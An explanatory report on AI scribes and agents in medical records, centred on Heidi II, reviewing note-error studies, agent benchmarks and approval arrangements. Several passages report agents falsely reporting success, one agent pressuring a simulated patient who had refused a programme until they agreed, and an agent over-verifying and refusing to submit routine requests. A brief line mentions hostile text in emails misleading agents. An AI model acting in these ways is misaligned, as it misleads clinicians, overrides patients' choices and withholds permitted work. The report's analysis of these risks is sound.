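Other scribe companies have the same problem. Tortus, a British company, advertised an earlier agent called O.S.L.E.R., which it said could see the screen and use the mouse and keyboard in any EHR. The agent was then still in development with hospitals in the UK and the US. With Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which also began with dictation and notes, the employer decides which agents are available and clinicians choose from those, according to Microsoft's *Use Dragon Copilot AI apps and agents*. Heidi instead lets a single doctor subscribe and start using agents, in line with how its scribe spread. This is quicker for the doctor but gives an employer less time to check what the agent can access.

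Heidi's position outside the EHR also has an advantage, because an agent that stays inside the EHR may not reach the other systems clinicians use. Heidi says they typically use four to six systems during a visit. In the immunisation example, an EHR company's agent could more easily identify Ana and Ben, but Heidi's agent would be more useful if Divya's Australian record had arrived as an email attachment, or if the practice kept its recall list in a spreadsheet.

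## How accurate are the notes that the agents start from?

Several of Heidi's agents work from the visit note, so a mistake in the note can pass into what they produce. One example job on Heidi's home page reads the finished note, checks which of the clinician's pinned templates apply, and drafts the referral, the letter back to the GP or a care plan. Heidi does not mention a check against the transcript for this job.

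In a test by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), reported in *One note in three*, a scribe recorded a patient's ibuprofen for period pain as nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. An error like this can mislead the next person who opens the chart. If an agent copies it into a referral letter, it also reaches a specialist at another hospital under the GP's name, and the specialist's staff may enter it in a second record. Correcting the note later does not correct the letter. Heidi's agent skips any document that already exists for the visit, so the GP may have to correct the letter by hand.

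Agents can also miss tasks when a note omits or misdescribes a plan. In another job, Heidi checks the day's notes for things the clinician promised to do, such as chasing a result, and offers to add any that are not yet on the task list. It cannot find a promise that the note leaves out. In the test by Fox and colleagues, one patient still had to arrange an ECG (a heart tracing) with reception, but the note recorded the ECG as done in the clinic that day, so an agent reading the note would have no reason to list it as something to book.

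The agent links each item to the line of the note it came from, so a clinician can check that the agent copied it correctly. But if the note is wrong, the linked line contains the same error and seems to confirm the item.

### From a fair inference to an invented finding

A scribe has to interpret what it hears, because a note without any inference would just be a transcript. Heidi argues on its testing page that hallucination (content that the source does not support) comes from taking this inference too far. Its example is a patient with chest tightness. The last column below adds what could happen if an agent turned each version of the note into a letter to a cardiologist.

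| What the patient said | What the note contains | Possible effect on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| "Chest tightness when I walk upstairs" | "Exertional chest tightness" | The symptom is correct and in the usual medical terms |
| The same | "Exertional chest tightness, suggestive of cardiac aetiology" | The letter adds an opinion that the GP may share but did not state |
| The same | "Exertional angina" | The patient arrives with a diagnosis that nobody made |
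| Nothing about symptoms on exertion | "Denies exertional symptoms" | The cardiologist may treat the case as less urgent |

Most doctors would accept the first version and reject the last two. They could reasonably disagree about the second, which suggests a heart problem without diagnosing one. The invented denial may be the hardest to spot, because notes are full of such negatives and a GP who nearly always asks about exertion may not remember that she didn't ask today.

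The measured error rate depends heavily on what reviewers count as an error. Vachhani and colleagues (2026), who work for another documentation software company, counted errors in the same notes under two rules. Fox and colleagues report that the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when clinically reasonable inferences no longer counted as errors.

### Heidi's studies of its own notes

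In August 2026, Heidi's researchers posted two papers on medRxiv, a website for medical preprints. In one, *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, Henry Bergman and ten colleagues compared a note from Heidi with a note from a clinician for each of 385 simulated consultations across five countries. Using the same consultations for both makes the comparison fairer, because neither side gets the easier patients.

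The study's main result, which Heidi puts on its home page, is that Heidi's unedited notes were 60% less likely than the clinicians' notes to contain a serious documentation error. It counts in Heidi's favour that the notes were unedited, since a clinician is supposed to correct the draft before using it. But all eleven of the study's authors worked for Heidi. Fox and colleagues also note that none of the scribe companies whose studies they cite, including Heidi, has published the full method behind its numbers, so outsiders can't repeat the count on another company's notes.

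The 60% figure is hard to interpret without the two rates behind it, which the home page does not give. A fall from 10% of notes to 4% would be a 60% reduction, and so would a fall from 61% to 24%. In the second case, 24% of Heidi's notes would still contain a serious error.

The preprint reports error rates for Heidi's notes, but they depend on who looked for the errors. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, while clinicians working without its help found them in 6.2%. Either figure may include errors less serious than those in the 60% claim, so neither can be applied directly to that claim.

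A comparison between two sets of notes can still be sound when the rates are uncertain, provided the reviewer treats both sets alike. Differences in length could make that harder. Doctors often write short notes and leave out what they don't expect to need. A reviewer with the full transcript may count each omission as an error, which would favour software that writes down more. Some omissions would be real errors, such as a missing allergy, but others would make no difference to the patient.

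The other preprint, *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?*, tests the kind of automated judge used in such studies, a language model that compares a note with the transcript and flags errors. Bergman and three colleagues registered their plan in advance and blinded the study, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the result. Heidi says on its home page that its judge agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other.

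That is a low standard. When the researchers asked ten clinicians whether flagged errors were genuine, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. The judge may still be useful for comparing two versions of the software, but the study can't show that it finds the true number of errors, because the clinicians did not agree on that number.

Heidi also cites a study of speech recognition in 77 languages, in which 97.5% of transcription errors carried low clinical risk and fewer than 1 in 200 carried high or critical risk. These are shares of errors, so the risk to a patient depends on how many errors a transcript contains, a number the home page does not include. If there were 100 errors per visit, nearly every second visit could have a serious one, compared with fewer than one visit in 20 if there were ten.

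### Comparisons with notes written by people

In an independent study from the US veterans' health system, notes written by people scored higher than notes written by other AI scribes. Ashok Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary care visits. Eleven AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The raters used a modified version of the PDQI-9, a note-quality questionnaire. The modified version rates ten qualities on a five-point scale, for a maximum of 50 points.

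HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* reports that human notes scored higher than AI notes in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with low back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3. UW Medicine (2026) reports that the AI scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, averaging at least one point lower than people on each.

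The researchers made some recordings difficult on purpose. Speakers had accents in two visits, as NEJM Clinician reports. One visit had background noise, and in one both people wore masks. In the masked visit, for chest pain, people scored 42.2 points and AI scored 34.8, a much smaller gap than in the back pain case, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. Muffled speech alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the low AI scores.

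The study measured the notes' quality, not their accuracy. A well-organised note with one wrong dose can score higher than a rambling note with every fact right. The questionnaire may also be unreliable. In an older study cited by Fox and colleagues, Walker and colleagues (2017) had raters score 220 emergency department notes twice, and the two sets of scores barely correlated (0.07). The veterans' study reduced some of this noise by using six raters per note, and a gap of more than 23 points is too large for one harsh rater to explain. But the study doesn't disclose the vendors, so it gives no score for Heidi.

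Studies also differ in how people write the comparison notes. In the veterans' study, they worked from recordings, with no patient present and no others waiting. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (2026), an Australian study, came closer to general practice. Family doctors played the GP in four simulated consultations based on exam cases, and the study compared their notes with those of four scribes sold in Australia. Three GPs rated the notes blind, also using a modified PDQI-9. With five notes per consultation, the study had only 20 notes, which may be enough to find a large difference in quality but is far too few to measure how often a scribe makes a rare error, such as naming the wrong drug.

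A South African preprint, *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, compared AI notes with notes that staff at Groote Schuur Hospital had handwritten during 49 real encounters, and the results favoured the AI notes. The software worked from raw audio, and no clinician corrected its notes. Handwritten notes from a hospital shift are probably easier to beat than notes by someone with a recording and time to listen.

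Heidi's result and the veterans' result could both be right, because the two studies differed in the software, the human notes and the outcome they measured. A practice thinking of buying Heidi would benefit most from comparing Heidi's notes with those its own doctors write on a normal afternoon, but none of these studies can provide that comparison.

### An audit of three unnamed scribes

Fox and colleagues counted errors in the notes instead of scoring their quality. In June and August 2026, they ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Most of the consultations came from published sets of simulated British and American visits, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. They don't name the scribes, so the audit gives no error rate for Heidi.

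The researchers used AI models to look for errors in the notes. One model searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript, with instructions to reject it if the note was reasonably defensible. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Some findings describe the same error, so the share of notes with a finding is more reliable than the total number of findings.

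Medication and allergy errors were the largest group, and several would be dangerous in a letter. One note listed half the paracetamol dose the clinician had prescribed. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

Other errors misstated what happened in the visit. Two scribes wrote up telephone calls as if the clinician had examined the patient, and a referral based on such a note would give a specialist findings from an examination that never took place. A clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. One clinician suggested a thumb splint but immediately changed it to a wrist brace, and two scribes recorded the thumb splint as fitted.

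The test was harder than normal use in one way, because none of the scribes had access to a patient record. They often invented a patient's name or sex when the recording did not supply it, whereas a scribe linked to an EHR would normally get these details from the record. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. That is close to the 24.4% from Heidi's automated reviewer, but the match means little because the consultations and counting rules were different.

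The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need checking. They also published every finding with the supporting part of the transcript, along with the instructions they gave the models, which makes their work unusually easy to check. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, reviewed 33 findings and upheld 32. But the audit has no human notes for comparison, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better.

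Errors like these also occur outside tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong. Tim Cooper, Heidi's clinical director for the UK and Ireland, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. The audit suggests they should look hardest at medication, allergies, examination findings, diagnoses, and plans written up as already done. It did not test whether clinicians catch such errors before signing.

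### Why the rates differ so much

Fox and colleagues measured how much their result depended on the rules for counting errors. They reviewed the same possible errors in 115 of the notes again under a more lenient instruction, which counts more of them as errors. The strict instruction told the model to reject a possible error if the note was defensible. The lenient one told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

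| Who reviewed the 115 notes | Instruction | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| The harsher model, which rejected more of the possible errors | Strict | 27.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | Strict | 27.8% |
| The gentler model alone | Strict | 54.8% |
| The harsher model | Lenient | 96.5% |

The error rate for the same notes ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the instruction. A scribe company could use the strict instruction to advertise that most of its notes have no errors, while a critic could use the lenient one to say that almost every note from the same software contains an error, and both claims would be accurate.

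The right standard of accuracy depends partly on how the note will be used, so neither end of the range is the true rate. In a GP's own record, a detail under the wrong heading may not matter to a reader. It might matter more if an agent uses the note, because an agent that looks for follow-up work only in the plan will miss a blood test that the scribe put under the patient's history.

The count can also depend on how researchers ask clinicians to look for errors. In Heidi's study, clinicians working unaided found errors in far fewer notes than the automated reviewer did. But the two clinicians in the audit by Fox and colleagues accepted nearly every error that the researchers showed them, including all 13 in the sample that the strict review had rejected. People may miss errors on their own but recognise them when someone points them out, in which case Heidi's 6.2% is too low. Or they may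 tend to agree with whatever a researcher has flagged, which would make the audit's 32 out of 33 less impressive than it looks.

Error rates also depend on whether a study counts sentences or notes. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check nearly 13,000 sentences in notes written by language models, and they found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. That rate isn't directly comparable to the 31.3% figure, which counts notes. If a note has 20 sentences and the errors are spread at random, about one note in four would contain at least one hallucination. The study also found that the notes left out content from 3.45% of the transcript sentences. The researchers had ties to a scribe company.

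The share of errors counted as omissions is especially sensitive to the audit method. Omissions make up between 54% and 86% of all errors in the human audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own, where the figure is 23.1%. The strict models often classified a missing fact as too minor to count or as present elsewhere in the note. A model can check a dose against the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned a patient's job is a matter of judgement.

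Heidi makes much the same argument about single error rates. It says a "2% hallucination rate" counts an invented drug and a reordered sentence equally, and depends as much on the test as on the product. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the "60% less likely" claim on Heidi's home page.

### How Heidi tests its notes

Heidi runs seven kinds of check, which it calls layers, on every new version of the scribe. It compares their results because a disagreement between two layers may reveal a problem that one of them missed.

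| Layer | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Programmatic detectors | Obvious failures, such as an empty note or the wrong language |
| Lexical similarity | Changes in wording and format compared with a reference |
| Semantic similarity | Changes in meaning when the wording differs |
| Structured clinical entity extraction | Whether drugs, allergies, diagnoses and findings in the transcript appear in the note |
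| Targeted judges | Known types of error, such as invented drugs or missing advice on when to seek help |
| Domain judges | Any other problems with accuracy, detail or personal style |
| Human review | Whether the other six layers are right |

The chest tightness example shows why one check is not enough. "Exertional angina" is close in meaning to what the patient said, so a semantic check might let it through, and Heidi acknowledges that this layer cannot detect plausible inventions. A judge would have to catch the unsupported diagnosis. If the note left out the chest tightness, the fourth layer should catch the omission, because it checks whether each finding in the transcript appears in the note.

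Before a release, Heidi runs the new version on its full set of test cases and compares the results with the current version's. Heidi's clinicians review the outputs that the checks flag. A version must pass the safety checks before Heidi considers whether its notes are better written, so one that leaves out patients' allergies should not be released just because it is faster or its notes are tidier. The checks continue after release.

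The fourth layer is important because AI judges are poor at noticing omissions. In a companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested judges on notes known to be missing a fact. The judges could usually tell a clean note from one with added or altered content, but they did little better than chance at detecting missing content. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but the better of the two methods they tried still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. Heidi's layer works on a similar principle, but the company has not said how many omissions it catches.

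Comparing a note with the transcript also can't reveal mistakes in the transcript itself. If the speech recognition transcribes "Celebrex" as "Celexa", a note that lists Celexa still matches the transcript. Heidi therefore tests speech recognition separately. The usual measure is the word error rate, the share of words that differ from a correct transcript. Heidi points out that one misheard drug name barely changes this rate but can matter more than all the other errors together. The company is also cautious about treating a low number of edits by clinicians as proof that a draft was right.

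Heidi treats human review as the "ground truth" for the other six layers, but in Heidi's preprint, clinicians often disagreed about which flagged errors were genuine. One group of reviewers might therefore approve a version that another group would stop. Several reviewers per note and written rules for borderline cases would help. Heidi says it aims to publish what it measures and what each measure misses, but its page on testing gives neither the results of the seven layers nor the score a version needs to pass.

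The page covers the scribe and Evidence but describes no test for the letters that agents write from a note. Heidi tests the step from speech to transcript, the step from transcript to note, and the two together. Writing a referral letter from the note adds a third step. A practice could compare a sample of the agent's letters with the transcripts, because comparing them with the notes would miss any errors already in the notes.

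## How reliable are AI agents that work in medical records?

No public test of Heidi II's agents seems to exist. In late October 2026, Heidi's evaluation page covered only the scribe and Evidence. Heidi says there that the two products need separate tests because they do different work, and by the same reasoning agents need their own. Software that writes a good note may still choose the wrong patient, fail to complete a form or send a message twice.

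The closest evidence comes from tests of other agents, mostly in simulated records. Heidi has not named the model behind its agents, so these results cannot replace a test of Heidi II. They are more useful for showing which kinds of work agents do well and where they tend to fail.

### MIRA, an agent that diagnoses

The best-known result, also one of the most favourable, comes from *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026). Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested MIRA, an agent that diagnoses emergency patients and plans their treatment, on 574 real cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records.

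MIRA worked in a simulated EHR. It questioned a second AI system, which played the patient and answered only from the history in the original record. MIRA could then ask for examination findings, order blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs, schedule surgery and admit the patient. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases, ranging from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia.

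The researchers also gave 311 of the cases to doctors, who used the same simulated record and patient. MIRA got 87.8% right, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a mixed group of six, four of whom were still in training. MIRA also asked for a physical examination, a routine step, in 97.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the board-certified physicians.

This is good evidence that an agent can gather information from a record over many steps and reach the right conclusion. But every patient had one of only eight conditions, and the simulator had results only for tests the hospital had done. The doctors had to interview the patient by chat, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

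MIRA's score is weak evidence about administrative work, which is what Heidi's agents do. A diagnosis can be right even if the agent ordered an unnecessary blood test. But a referral needs the right patient, clinic and attachments, and one mistake can delay it by weeks.

### Complete tasks in a simulated record

MedAgentBench, an early test from Stanford University, had agents look up information in a record and place orders. Doctors wrote its 300 tasks, and its simulated record covered 100 patients, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. Most tasks needed only one action, such as finding a single lab result.

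Some of the same researchers then built a harder test, *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), with 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agent has to read the patient's record, decide what to do, place the orders or prescriptions and write up the plan, which takes 27 tool calls on average. Each task has about seven checkpoints, and the agent must pass all of them to complete the task.

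In May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single try. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested 22 models on the same tasks, and by November the best score was 62%, from Claude Fable 5.1. That is fast progress, but the best agent still failed more than a third of the time.

A failed task would not necessarily have harmed anyone. Liu and colleagues examined the failures of two leading models and found few outright wrong conclusions. More often, the agent's answer was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. A GP could quickly add the missing line to a draft if she noticed the gap.

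The November results also include failure rates for each kind of checkpoint. The last column shows the median failure rate among the ten models with the best overall scores.

| Kind of checkpoint | Failure rate, Claude Fable 5.1 | Failure rate, median of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data in the record | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| Clinical reasoning | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| Carrying out an action | 10.7% | 17.4% |
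| Documentation | 13.1% | 14.6% |

Agents were much better at finding data than at using it. This is encouraging for pre-charting, which is mostly finding data, although the agent also has to decide which results to include in the summary. Referrals and orders depend more on using the data.

### Administrative work, one case at a time and in a queue

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work closer to Heidi's, with 135 tasks covering insurance approvals, refused claims and orders for medical equipment. The agent operates a simulated EHR, two insurance portals and a fax system through the screen. One portal imitates Availity, the service that Heidi's example job uses to check patients' insurance.

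In April 2026, the best agent completed 36.3% of these tasks. The two strongest agents passed about 96% of the steps that involved finding information, but only 66% and 71% of the steps that finish a task, such as submitting a form or sending a fax. Agents often avoided downloading and uploading files, and they forgot details from earlier screens unless they had written them down.

Newer models would probably do better, and models trained for this work might too. Bedi and colleagues trained an open model on 100 of the tasks. Its success rate on the other 35 rose by 23 percentage points to 40%, well above the best untrained model in the same comparison. A company could therefore beat the public scores by training a model on many examples of real office work.

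A third test, *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), was harder still. It gave agents 75 American cases and a handbook of 1,290 documents. The agents had to request insurance approval, review such requests on the insurer's behalf, or enrol patients in care programmes. The best agent completed 28.0% of cases in May. The newer models in the November comparison did no better, with a top score of 25.3%.

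That difference is too small to show that agents got worse, because the test has few cases and an AI judge decides part of the score. When Chen and colleagues had a second AI model regrade the best agent's work, its score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. Still, the progress on PhysicianBench did not carry over to these cases. The cases require more interpretation of insurance rules than most of Heidi's example jobs, so agents would probably do better on a simple briefing or a reminder.

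Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment directly relevant to Routines, in which they gave two agents a queue of 25 cases to finish in one session. The agents completed 3.8% of the queued cases on average, compared with 21% and 24% when they worked on one case at a time. They opened many cases at once and saved partial work, but finished few of them. One agent never filled its context window (the amount of text a model can read at once), so a larger window would probably not have solved the problem.

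Starting a fresh run for each patient would avoid much of this. Heidi has not said whether Routines work this way, so a practice could ask before setting up a job for 900 patients.

All of these tests took place in simulations, which are easier than a clinic in some ways and harder in others. HealthAdminBench is easier because it leaves out login codes, session timeouts and changes to the screen layout. PhysicianBench is harder because its agents had to work alone, whereas Heidi's agent can ask a clinician for a missing detail. A wrong order disappears when a simulation ends, but somebody may act on one in a live record.

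### Searching a whole patient list

Most of these tasks concern one patient, but a panel sweep covers every patient on the panel. The closest evidence comes from a British system that answers questions about patient lists. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that 128 NHS staff tried the system at practices with 148,319 patients in total. One practice manager wanted a list of people aged 75 or older who took at least 15 medications and had not had a medication review.

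The agent turns such a request into a database query, and ordinary software runs it. The agent never sees patient data. The researchers took 82 questions from real use and compared the agent's lists with those a correct query would produce.

When each question started a new chat, the agent found 74% of the right patients on average, and 71% of the patients it listed were correct. In one long chat, the best version found 76% of the right patients. It gave each search to a separate agent, which returned a short answer. A simpler version found only 12%, because search results from earlier questions piled up in the text it had to read.

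An agent that finds 75% of the patients it should would miss ten in a search for 40 overdue children. That figure is an average, and results probably vary widely, with some lists complete and others mostly wrong. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, so a current model might find more. But even a more capable model could misread an ambiguous word such as "overdue".

Whichever model it uses, the British system has the advantage of showing the user the logic of the query, such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide", so a nurse can see at a glance whether a condition is missing. If an agent instead reads hundreds of charts one by one, she may have no single rule to check.

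### Why long tasks fail

An agent can be good at every step and still fail many of its tasks. If each step of a 20-step task succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the agent completes the whole task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If each step succeeds 95% of the time, that falls to about 36%.

Checking and retrying can change this a lot. Suppose the software checks every step, never rejects correct work, and retries a step once when it catches an error. The table gives the chance that all 20 steps end up right.

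| Success per step | No check | Check catches half the errors | Check catches nine in ten errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 86% |

With a check that catches nine errors in ten, the weaker agent does slightly better than the stronger agent with no check.

In practice, an agent's errors are not independent. In HealthAdminBench, the agent with the best score on individual steps passed 82.8% of them. With between 12 and 13 steps per task, it would have completed about 9% of tasks if its errors were independent. It completed about 27% because its errors were concentrated in some tasks. Assuming independent errors is therefore too pessimistic here, although 27% is still far below 82.8%.

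The same clustering makes retries less useful. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of PhysicianBench tasks on a single try. If its failures had been independent, three tries would have included at least one success on about 85% of tasks, but Liu and colleagues found a success on only 57%. Retrying can help when a page fails to load, but an agent that misunderstood the request will probably misunderstand it again.

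Someone also has to know which try was right. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks correctly on all three tries, so a Routine could work one Monday and fail the next on the same kind of data.

In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) kept the models the same and added software that gathers evidence, tracks progress, verifies results and helps the agent recover from errors. Across eight models and three test environments, the chance of at least one success in three tries rose in 19 of the 24 combinations. On administrative tasks, Qwen3.7-Max rose from 25% to 48%, but GPT-5.4 fell from 27% to 11%, even though it completed more of the individual steps. The researchers designed the software they were testing. They also compared it as a package, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from verification alone.

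Too much checking can also stop an agent from finishing. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the handbook, the agent handled insurance approvals slightly better with both the medical and procedural parts removed than with only one removed. With one part left, it kept verifying details and refused to submit the request when it was unsure. In a clinic, this caution may be right for a doubtful prescription, but it would be a nuisance for a routine reminder.

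The most dependable checks are narrow ones that ordinary software can do, such as comparing the patient number on a letter with the number on the chart, or looking in the record for an order that the agent reports having placed. Having the same model check its work is less dependable because it may repeat the same misreading. Clinicians can also review the work, but their review has limits too.

Panel sweeps need a different calculation, because an error in one patient's entry doesn't necessarily affect the others. If an agent is right about 99% of 900 patients, it will be wrong about nine of them. The chance of a perfect list is close to zero, so a practice needs to know how many errors to expect, and whether the agent will send unnecessary reminders or miss patients who need one.

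### Mistakes that come with acting

An agent that can send messages and change records can make mistakes beyond writing a misleading summary. The tests cover some of these mistakes much better than others.

An agent might mix up patients, for example by putting Ben's results in a letter about Ana. Tang and Wang treat this as a separate kind of failure, and an agent in their test loses credit if it finds the right evidence but attaches it to the wrong person. PhysicianBench is less useful for measuring this error because it loads only one patient's record for each task, so the agent has little opportunity to open the wrong chart. The risk is greater in a practice with thousands of patients.

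In the two models that Liu and colleagues examined closely, the most common failure in carrying out actions was writing the correct action in the note without placing the order. This may be worse than omitting the action from both the note and the orders, because the next doctor reads that the test has been ordered and has no reason to order it.

If the connection drops just after an agent sends a recall message to a child's parents, the message may or may not have gone through. If the agent sends it again, the parents may get two copies. If it wrongly treats the first as delivered, they may get none. A common safeguard is to give each message a unique number so that the system can reject duplicates, but Heidi has not said whether it does this.

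In χ-Bench, 23.3% of failed runs lacked a required final action. In another 5.7% of failed runs, the agent pressed a simulated patient who had refused to join a care programme, changing and widening the offer until the patient agreed. A recall job could similarly press parents by email if it ignored a note that they had declined a vaccine.

**An incomplete list can look complete.** An agent may stop after the first page of results, or treat missing data as a "no". Scale AI's *CliniCARE-Bench* tests whether agents recognise when a question can't be answered from the record. For each of 750 cases, the agent answers yes or no, or reports that the data are missing or medically ambiguous. The best of 16 systems chose the right answer 76.1% of the time. In a sweep, such an agent would sometimes put a patient like Divya, whose vaccinations were in a scanned foreign record, on the wrong list.

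Agents may also report success when they have failed. *BABA-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research outside medicine in which false reports of success made up 3% to 75.8% of failures, depending on the test. Heidi's software is supposed to report tasks it can't complete, but it can report only the failures it detects. A sweep could make such errors easier to spot by reporting how many patients it checked, how many it skipped and why. If the practice has 900 patients and the report covers 850, the nurse can see that 50 are missing.

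Heidi lists a test of resistance to manipulation only for Evidence, but hostile text in an email or scanned letter could also mislead an agent.

An agent's saved preferences can become outdated. Suppose a GP tells Heidi to send heart referrals to a particular cardiologist, who retires the following year. An agent that still follows this preference may write otherwise correct letters to a doctor who no longer practises. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that the second version of MedAgentBench adds an instruction to the agent's memory after each failure to help it learn. Those instructions can become outdated too.

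Most of the tests would not reveal this problem. Tang and Wang, for instance, start every run with a new conversation and restore the record to its original state. This makes the comparison fair but leaves no time for a preference to become outdated. A practice could reduce the risk by reviewing saved preferences whenever a clinician leaves, a guideline changes or a clinic moves.

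## Who approves an agent's work, and how many errors does approval catch?

Heidi relies on human approval to catch its agents' mistakes. In the Heidi II release, the company says that clinical judgement stays with the clinician and that agents "should be met with friction", which presumably means steps that slow them down so a person can check their work. On launch day, it also published a blog post, *Why friction is essential for Agents in healthcare*, by Henry Bergman, the first author of its studies of note accuracy.

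The amount of friction depends on the workflow and on settings that the clinician or organisation chooses. Two practices could therefore run the same agent under different rules.

Heidi's internal clinical safety teams review features before and after release. In July 2026, Heidi (2026) also set up a 12-person American advisory board, mostly clinicians and including one Heidi employee, to review upcoming features. Neither group checks the individual referral letters that agents write, so the clinic has to check them.

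### Which actions need approval?

Heidi does not seem to have published a list of actions that always need approval. Its clearest rule, given on its fact page, is that a qualified clinician must review and verify all outputs before they become final in the medical record. But much of an agent's work, such as emailing a patient or adding a row to a spreadsheet, never enters the record.

| Action | What Heidi says about approval |
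|---|---|
| Adding a note or document to the record | A clinician must review it first |
| Messaging a patient | In Heidi's example jobs, the agent sends the message after the clinician approves it |
| Reading charts and writing a briefing | The clinician reviews the result |
| Changing a calendar or spreadsheet | No general rule |
| Running a scheduled Routine | The Routine starts automatically; approvals depend on the workflow and settings |

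Heidi's earlier wording was stricter. In July 2025, Heidi told the American Psychiatric Association that human oversight was required, and that clinicians could review and edit every output before approving it for "any clinical or administrative purpose". That answer described a scribe, which produced text for someone else to use. The 2026 wording seems to let a clinic turn off approval for some jobs, and Heidi does not say whether any approvals are mandatory.

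On a page about healthcare automation, Heidi says its agents act only when the clinician "gives approval for the workflow". This could mean that a GP approves each letter, or that she approves the whole job once. It is unclear whether approving a weekly immunisation Routine in November also covers the messages it drafts in March. The person who sets up the Routine may not be a clinician, since Pennic reports that practice administrators can also save Routines.

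A practice can test this by creating a fictional patient with a staff member's email address, running the Routine, and seeing whether a message arrives before anyone has approved it.

### Approving each action, a batch or a sample

Suppose an immunisation sweep produces 30 reminders. The nurse could open each message, compare it with the child's chart and send it. This is slow, but she might notice that Divya's scanned record shows she already had the vaccines, or remember that Ben's mother is in hospital.

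She could also review a list of all 30 and approve them together. Batch approval works well for catching errors that affect every message, such as the wrong phone number for the clinic. An error about one child is easier to miss because Divya's row looks like the other 29.

A third arrangement is to let the agent send the messages and check a sample afterwards. This can't stop a wrong message from reaching a family, but it can show that a job has started to go wrong. The check is more likely to find errors when they are common. If an agent sends 900 messages and nine are wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one of the nine. A sample of 100 has a chance of about 65%. But if a fault makes one message in five wrong, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include a wrong message.

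If the practice approves only the Routine, nobody has checked any of the messages. The nurse has approved an instruction such as "remind parents whose child is overdue", and the agent may misread it.

None of these arrangements catches a child the agent left out. To catch that error, the nurse needs a separate list to compare with the agent's, such as one the EHR produces from a fixed rule.

### Utah's pilot loosens review in stages

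A pilot in Utah uses these forms of review in sequence. It began on 5 October 2026 and lets software from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The software can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

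PHTI, an American institute that evaluates health technology, describes four levels of autonomy for clinical AI in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026). They range from assistive tools to software that works on its own under a defined protocol. Most products on sale are at the lower two levels, and PHTI argues that clinical AI has to move towards the upper two to deliver its full value. The Utah pilot is an attempt to make that move gradually.

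If the physician finds no serious error in 100 prescriptions during the first stage, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every serious error.

A practice could use the same approach with Heidi II, for example by approving the first 100 referral letters one by one before it relaxes the settings. It would need a separate count for each kind of job, because an agent that handles reminders well may still make mistakes in referrals, and it might have to restart the counts when Heidi changes the underlying model. Nolla's software does one narrow job under a state-approved plan, whereas a Heidi customer has to decide for itself when to supervise its agents less.

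### What clinicians change when they review notes

The best evidence on review in ordinary practice comes from scribes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, where 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts for errors, usually within a day of the visit.

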